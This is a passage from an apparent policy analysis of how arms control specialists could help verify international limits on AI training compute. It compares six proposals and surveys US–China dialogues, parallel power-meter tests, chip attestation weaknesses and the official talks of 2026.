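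Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a treaty with many members, run by a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when it saw something unusual. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically. They favour automatic triggers because states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the suspected violator. Under MIRI's draft, the suspected violator could be one of the great powers with a veto.

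They also point out that an AI inspectorate would have to recruit from the same people as leading AI companies, where a senior machine learning engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000. The inspectorate's procedures would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work.

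But they assumed a treaty existed and did not say what it would limit or at what threshold. They deferred the settings of the automatic triggers and the terms on which inspectors would enter a site to later work. So two days with a large group of arms control people did not produce a precise proposal.

Krawec wrote *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) alone and could be as specific as she liked. She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She has also given a presentation on how the agency collects public information, and she describes its database in detail. Software gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries for their countries.

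Krawec considers a public database of this kind for AI highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium. The third tool she discusses at length is a confidential, itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre, which she rates as low. The running case needs this inventory more than the other two tools. Krawec says the obstacle is that no international authority has the power to demand one. A better-informed drafting committee could not change that.

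Specialists also sign general texts. The open letter *red lines* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. One of the signatories it quotes, Ahmet Üzümcü, knows well what verification involves. He is a former director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and while he led it, its inspectors oversaw the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons. He may not have helped to write the letter, but he evidently did not think that a call for verification had to include the details.

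The security dialogues included diplomats and retired generals for years. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue produced mainly policy ideas and principles, while the group that met in Thailand produced draft standards for testing weapons. Americans and Chinese can therefore work out details together, but that group took several years to do so, and it was not working on how the two countries could inspect each other.

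### Six texts on one scale

The table below gives one point if the writers raise a question and two if their answer is definite enough to apply, for example with a number, a deadline or a complete procedure. The scores cover agreements between states, not rules that governments apply to companies at home. The long study's score is based on its ten-page executive summary, so that its length doesn't give it an advantage.

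| Text | Limit | Threshold | Who declares | Evidence | Access | Secrets | Detection | Disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Harack and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| IDAIS, Venice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Casper and Mindermann, Singapore | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Krawec | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
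| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Another reader might change any total score by a point or two, but the gap between the top two texts and the rest is larger than that. Arms control or nonproliferation specialists wrote or helped write the two highest-scoring texts and the two lowest, so their involvement was not enough by itself to produce detail.

The texts at the top were written to help plan an agreement. Scher and colleagues wanted to draft one, and Harack and colleagues wanted to show how states could verify one. Krawec was looking for tools that might transfer from nuclear inspections, and the Uppsala group for patterns in old treaties, so neither needed to choose a limit on training compute. The wider technical group in Singapore named chips as a source of evidence but was setting research priorities, so it did not need a limit either.

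The Venice statement and the Uppsala article are the closest match in length, at about two pages each, and each followed a meeting of only a few days. The scientists' text scores slightly higher. This is probably the closest comparison of similar texts in the table, and it goes against the claim that specialists produce more detail. But the texts differ in other ways, because the Uppsala article has three authors and did not have to be acceptable to any Chinese or American official.

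The texts with specialists do better in the columns for detection and disputes. Three of the four, all but Krawec's, raise both questions, while the Venice and Singapore texts raise neither. Harack and colleagues, for instance, tell governments to decide how much certainty they need and what they would give up for a little more. They also ask whether a human should step in when an automatic check gives an ambiguous result. Specialists may therefore affect which questions a text raises more than how precisely it answers them. Six texts are too few to establish this, but it fits the earlier comparison of what engineers and negotiators focus on.

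No document scores two points for detection. Even a draft treaty with 24-hour deadlines does not specify the probability with which monitors must be able to catch a hidden training run. More specialists at the dialogues could have pointed out that this figure was missing, but only governments could supply it.

### Agreement and politics

Treaties also provide at least a rough test of every explanation except missing expertise. Government negotiators wrote them, so differences between treaties probably have little to do with whether anyone involved understood arms control.

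*Trust but Quantify*, by another group at the Uppsala event (Wan, Miars and colleagues), scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections are automatic. START I scored 58.7, the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8 and the Seabed Treaty 13.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored far below START I even though biological weapons are hardly less dangerous than the missiles START I limited.

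Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions mainly to politics. In the highest-scoring agreements, they argue, the parties had equal reason and ability to demand strict verification from each other. They also found that agreements among many states had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. This supports the consensus explanation, because a rule may be harder to agree on when more governments must accept it.

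Their evidence has limits. They chose the weights for the six features themselves, although readers can change the weights in an online tool, and they did not measure political conditions separately. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is also an awkward case, because it had the fourth-highest score but involved more than two parties and required only Iran to accept inspections. A strong group of states may be able to impose verification on a weaker one, but neither Washington nor Beijing could do that to the other over AI.

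The Biological Weapons Convention shows more directly that experts cannot make governments accept inspections. It took effect in 1975 without any procedure for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that defectors later exposed. In the early 1990s, government experts identified 21 possible verification measures, and negotiators then spent years writing a protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection to concern about proprietary information. AI companies have at least as many secrets to protect as drug companies do.

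On AI, the evidence about political limits is mixed. Chinese academics can publicly argue for verification. Dong argues that countries should build tools for checking each other before they trust each other, as they did in the Cold War, and that AI verification should assume that states may try to evade it. This seems to go further than the Shanghai statement, but Dong does not propose letting foreigners into Chinese data centres. Dong also complains that the American system of safety evaluations protects American companies, and recognises that a Chinese safety pledge without outside checks would not convince Washington. A more detailed joint statement would have had to address both objections.

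China's government was no more exact than the IDAIS scientists. The scientists signed their Shanghai statement on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, where China also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Concordia AI found the proposal's details and timelines vague. China's foreign ministry has plenty of experienced negotiators, so the vagueness presumably had causes other than missing expertise.

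Whether a text needs everyone's agreement seems to matter a great deal. Neither of the two detailed texts required a group of Chinese and Western scientists to approve every sentence, so we can't use the available texts to separate the effect of consensus from the effect of politics. Separating them would require a detailed text that a large group from one country had to approve, or one that a few Chinese and American authors wrote freely.

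### Tools, numbers and words

The Venice statement names several tools but leaves out deadlines and disputes between states. If immature technology were the main cause of the vague language, the scientists should have had more trouble with questions that depend on tools than with deadlines and disputes. A rule that a state must answer an accusation within five days, for example, requires no new technology.

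MIRI's draft also shows that states could begin with existing methods. Human inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips at declared sites. If this did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off until better methods were available. Few governments would accept that today, but their reasons would be cost and security. Immature technology does explain the narrower fact that nobody can promise cheap verification that protects secrets.

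The Beijing signatories agreed on a figure for safety spending but not for training compute, which fits the bargaining explanation better than missing expertise. A spending share applies equally to companies in both countries, but a compute threshold affects them unequally, so agreeing on one would have meant the bargaining that the organisers' guide advised against. One number is weak evidence, though, and the signatories may have known more about research budgets than about compute thresholds.

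Confusion over the word "verification" may have made the statements easier to sign, but it is less likely to explain why they lack detail, at least after Venice. Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which states can assess one another's compliance, so Trager and Duan clearly knew the treaty sense of the word. Casper and Mindermann knew that other authors use it differently. The Venice signatories also proposed declarations of training runs, which a drafter who thought verification meant testing a model would be unlikely to do.

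On this evidence, purpose and the need for agreement explain more of the vagueness than missing expertise does. That IDAIS included specialists is weak evidence by itself, because Yao was a convener and nobody has shown that anyone asked him to work on a protocol. Comparing what Trager and Duan signed in July 2025 gives stronger evidence, because their knowledge was the same in each case. Specialists could still matter in smaller ways, for example by adding a sentence on the speed of detection that everyone might have signed.

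Specialists may also have chosen projects that were going to be detailed anyway. A former nonproliferation official looking for useful work on AI would rather join a group drafting a treaty than one drafting an appeal. If so, the projects at the top of the table would have both specialists and detailed proposals even if the specialists had added none of the detail.

An experiment could show more than another comparison of published texts. An organiser could ask a dozen mixed groups of Chinese and Western AI scientists to spend the same day writing one page on how two states could verify declarations of large training runs. Half of the groups, picked at random, would include a hardware security engineer and a former inspector. Judges who did not know which groups had specialists would score the drafts on the eight questions, and every participant would say privately whether they would sign.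 If the drafts with specialists scored higher and just as many people were willing to sign them, missing expertise would probably explain more of the vague language than the present evidence suggests.

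## How could specialists be included, and at what cost?

The checks that the statements call for need specialists who can design them, try to defeat them and negotiate them, though a lack of expertise may be only a small reason the statements are vague. Organisers, laboratories and governments could include these specialists through four arrangements, which differ most in whose permission they need.

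| Arrangement | What it would produce | Who would have to agree | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at the main table | A few better sentences in a joint statement | Organisers and every signatory | The group drops any detail that one signatory dislikes |
| A separate technical group | A paper comparing several designs | Organisers, a funder and the members' employers | It chooses a level of risk for governments, or nobody uses its paper |
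| Parallel national tests | Measurements of the same method in both countries | Two laboratories and, in practice, their governments | Each side keeps its best ways of cheating to itself |
| Specialists advising official talks | Terms that governments could adopt | Both leaderships and several ministries | The advisers know what to ask for but cannot commit anyone |

### Extra seats or a separate group

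Two more seats at an IDAIS meeting would cost little beyond travel, and might add a sentence on the speed of detection. More detailed wording would have a harder time. Suppose each signatory has a 97 per cent chance of accepting a particular clause, and decides independently of the others. The chance that everybody accepts it is then:

32 signatories: 0.97^32 ≈ 38 per cent

8 signatories: 0.97^8 ≈ 78 per cent

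People at a meeting persuade one another, so the real figures would differ, but a small group can usually agree on more.

A former negotiator might be most useful at the main table for judging what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial AI safety work to rate 12 topics for official US–China talks. The former officials gave better than even odds of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but one would expect such a gap, since the former officials have negotiated with Beijing and most of the unofficial group have not.

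A separate technical group would avoid the drafting problem, because the main dialogue can receive its paper without endorsing it. Four specialists from each country might spend six months on a single question, such as how well three methods would detect a hidden run on 8,000 chips and what each would reveal to inspectors. The organisers' 2023 guide allows for working groups. Nobody in government would have to sign anything, but the specialists' employers would have to release them and a funder would have to pay for their time.

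The Geneva experts of 1958 ended up choosing a tolerable risk on behalf of governments, which is one way such a group can go wrong. A group on AI could instead present at least two verification designs, with the expected failures of each, and leave the choice to others.

Offering several designs would also reduce the risk of settling too early on one technique. In 2024, a technical group might reasonably have built its whole plan around remote attestation, because companies were already selling it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract cryptographic keys from current Intel and AMD server processors, including Intel's attestation keys. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a state has such access in its own data centres and could use a stolen attestation key to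 forge reports.

Software engineers can patch many mistakes within days, but a mistake in a chip can persist for years, because chips take years to design and then stay in use for years more. Specialists can make this lock-in worse, since people who have spent a career on one method tend to favor it. The group therefore needs members who would enjoy finding ways to defeat one another's proposals.

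### The same test in two countries

An American and a Chinese laboratory could each attach a power meter to the same type of chip, run the same open-source models and publish how often they could detect training from the readings. Neither would have to hand over a secret model or let foreigners into its buildings. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Brookings quotes approvingly, calls such work "parallel" because neither side makes its work conditional on the other's. The Group of Scientific Experts used a more formal version of this arrangement to test its seismic network over many years.

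Either government could use the resulting numbers. If a meter catches all of 60 disguised training runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate is below about 5 per cent. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a miss. The laboratories would have to agree beforehand what counts as a disguise and a miss, or they could score the same runs differently, much as the seismologists of 1959 ended up with two formulas for the same explosions.

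Nvidia's H200 would be a convenient chip to start with. Gargiulo and Kulp used one for their power measurements. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200 remains the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, but Chinese companies have ordered few while they build up a domestic supply. A later round would have to include Chinese chips. The US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export rules, so an American laboratory would need legal advice before testing one.

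The disguises are the test's weak point, because a defence ministry that knew an excellent way to hide AI training would have good reason to keep it secret. A high score would therefore show only that the meter works against the disguises both sides were willing to share. Independent teams in a third country, such as Singapore, could supply others.

China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, on whether arms control is a suitable framework for AI at this stage: "The short answer is no." One reason he gave was that the data needed for such negotiations is lacking. Parallel tests could supply some of it before anyone commits to negotiating.

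### What happened in Geneva?

Specialists could advise official talks, which would put them closest to the people who can make commitments. The record of those talks is short, and American analysts disagree about the first round, held in Geneva in May 2024.

According to Asia Society, the US-China channel did not survive the change of US administration because generalists ran it, and the Geneva talks were sorely short of technical expertise. The White House's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology led the American side. The North America department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

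Brookings saw a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, and adds that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. It names the same two American leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center. Both men made their careers in national security policy and neither built or tested AI systems, so Asia Society seems more accurate about the leadership. Brookings may still be right about the lower-ranking American delegates. Both organizations think the next delegations need technical knowledge as well as political rank.

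### The official dialogue of 2026

The current dialogue began with the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to government talks on AI.

Those talks started in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed an American proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national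 security.

Days later, the presidents established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text calls it AI throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

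By November, the plan was to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The White House had promised another session of the AI dialogue by the end of November, but Bessent did not mention one in the remarks AsiaOne reported. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

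None of these steps commits either country to declare a training run or accept a check. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Arms control specialists could still be useful immediately, because they have dealt before with the questions the incident channel raises, such as what counts as an incident, how soon it must be reported, and who must answer a call at night. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023 the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary, although the two countries had a line for that purpose. A former negotiator could propose a monthly test call, which would at least show whether the other side answers.

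### Expertise without authority

Asia Society attributes slow progress to an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the power to make decisions, and the officials who have that power lack specialised knowledge.

The best American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Asia Society, it has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but it works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days. Two months later, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its test results.

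CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Andrew Yao helped to bring together, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. China's foreign ministry can represent the country abroad, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the ministries that control industry, security and data. An American engineer might therefore explain a monitoring system to Chinese diplomats who have no way to get it installed in a Chinese data centre.

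Asia Society is writing about system verification, which here means testing models. The gap is wider in the running case, because measuring a rival's computing takes a different set of skills. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has some experience of both kinds of work. It has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024, and its laboratories have developed equipment for verifying nuclear agreements for decades. Asia Society recommends the agency's experts for talks about weapons misuse, and they would be at least as useful on treaty verification. But because the agency maintains US nuclear weapons, Beijing may hesitate to discuss Chinese data centres with them.

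### The case for modest talks

In a Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue that technical officials should meet often to compare how they test models for cyberattack skills, weapons misuse and dangerous errors, and how they reduce those risks. This official dialogue would not be a negotiation, and neither side would make concessions. Red lines and limits on releases would wait until the two governments trusted each other more, and export controls would stay off the agenda.

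This is probably as much as either government would accept today. It would leave treaty verification specialists with little to do, because if neither side's restraint depends on the other's, neither has a promise to check. The two governments would learn each other's testing vocabulary, which should help later, but they could do this for years without learning anything about undeclared training runs.

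Bargaining is also hard to keep out of talks that the two governments have held alongside tariff negotiations. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Specialists could make this problem worse. To verify the running case, they would ask China for a register of its AI chips, from which American officials would also learn how many chips had reached China in breach of US export controls. A Chinese official might reasonably suspect that this was the purpose of the request.

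Hardware features raise the same suspicion. In July 2025, while members of Congress were proposing that exported chips report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip sold to China. Nvidia denied that there were any. A technical group could reduce the tension by studying methods that don't require American chips, such as outside power meters and cable taps, and by asking for totals rather than serial numbers, although totals would be harder to check.

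### What might rivals learn from each other?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in different areas would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Saad Siddiqui works for the organisation behind IDAIS, so he has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning is sound because a method for checking a declaration doesn't make anybody's model more capable.

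Some parts of verification are much more sensitive than others, though. The formula for sampling a log is in textbooks, but a detailed explanation of how a chip protects its secret key would help an attacker, and a new way to open a tamper-proof enclosure might help a rival steal a company's model weights. Organisers could begin with sampling and leave enclosures until both governments had approved the discussion.

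Under American law, telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as an export, even in conversation, but published research is generally exempt. A technical group could therefore discuss papers on attestation without a licence, as long as nobody added unpublished details from their work. The exemption favours academics over the company engineers who know how the newest chips fail.

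Legal permission may not be enough if political opposition grows. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a system together in Beijing. The programme ended soon afterwards, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. This happened even though the participants had chosen a subject in which both countries had a clear interest, and the accusations were mostly about other things.

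Meetings also reveal what each side knows, and more expert visitors can infer more from a careless answer. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it may also make officials in Beijing wary.

### Cryptography after November 2026

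Cryptographers have faced an additional difficulty since 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published results that its AI had found about lattice problems, the mathematics behind several schemes meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the main result does not break the current US standards but expects the attack to improve.

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to other findings about weaknesses that they had reported to the US government, and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. An American cryptographer who had seen such a finding might be unable to tell a Chinese colleague why a proposed scheme was unsafe. The colleague could work out where to look even from an awkward silence.

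Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of the zero-knowledge proof, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, keeping cryptographers away from Chinese colleagues would protect a secret only until somebody else found it. A sensible compromise would be to discuss what a verification system needs from its cryptography, but not unpublished attacks.

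The episode is also another reason not to commit to one technique. Verification hardware should let its owners replace a signature scheme when somebody breaks it. But anyone who can install a replacement can also install a weak scheme. The two states would therefore have to agree on who approves updates, and the cryptographers would need a negotiator's help with that.

### Who would do the work?

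Attending meetings takes surprisingly little of the engineers' time. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 unofficial AI safety dialogues between China and the West. If each held two meetings a year and invited two hardware engineers, who spent eight days on preparation, travel and discussion each time, the total would be

12 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 384 days

That is less than two person-years of work. Building prototypes costs far more. Ten engineers in each of two countries working for three years would come to 60 engineer-years. At $500,000 per engineer-year, the bottom of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues gave for senior machine learning engineers, the engineers would cost $30 million, not including chips.

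Money may not be enough to recruit specialists, because AI companies want the same people to protect their models from theft. Judging by attendance at the AViD workshop, a technical group of eight could find enough members, but several national testing programmes would soon compete for the same few dozen people.

Former arms control inspectors may have time to work on AI because inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, have ended. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but the two countries paused them in March 2020 and had not resumed them when it expired in February 2026. Even the most recent inspectors have been away from that work for more than six years, and fewer young people will learn it.

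The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may be a better source of specialists. It normally limits its staff to seven years' service, so inspectors regularly leave. They have inspected commercial plants whose owners had legitimate secrets, which is closer to inspecting a data centre than counting missiles is.

The US–China nuclear security dialogue of July 2026 is another possible source of specialists, and its participants already know people on the other side. Nuclear security mostly means protecting material from thieves and terrorists. Its experts understand seals, cameras and inventories, all of which a chip register would need, but they may never have had to judge whether a government was lying. An organiser should invite them to work on the register and find other specialists for the search for hidden data centres.

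### Could Chinese specialists take part?

China has arms control experts. Li Bin, a physicist who has long taught at Tsinghua University, was part of China's delegation to the test ban negotiations in the 1990s. China has also hosted international inspections of its chemical industry, so some of its officials have experience receiving inspectors. It has much less experience with the treaties that limited American and Russian missiles, because it never joined them.

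It is less certain whether Beijing would let these people discuss Chinese data centres. Kimmel believes China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and would rather catch up in nuclear weapons than accept limits while it is behind. Its leaders may think the same way about AI. But they might let specialists study verification as a research problem long before they would consider accepting it, and a technical group or parallel tests would allow that research without committing China to verification.

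Hardware engineers face more obstacles. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence joined the list in 2025, and Asia Society expects this to make the academy's participation in official talks awkward. Being on the list does not forbid a conversation about published research, and a Huawei employee contributed to the 2026 Singapore agenda. But an American university's lawyers may still advise against a joint project. Chinese engineers also have to satisfy their employers and comply with China's secrecy laws.

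Travel can also be a problem. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Organisers could hold the meeting in Singapore, invite university engineers who publish on chip security, and limit the agenda to published designs. This would exclude the people who know most about the newest Chinese chips, but university engineers could still build a power meter and try to make it give false readings.
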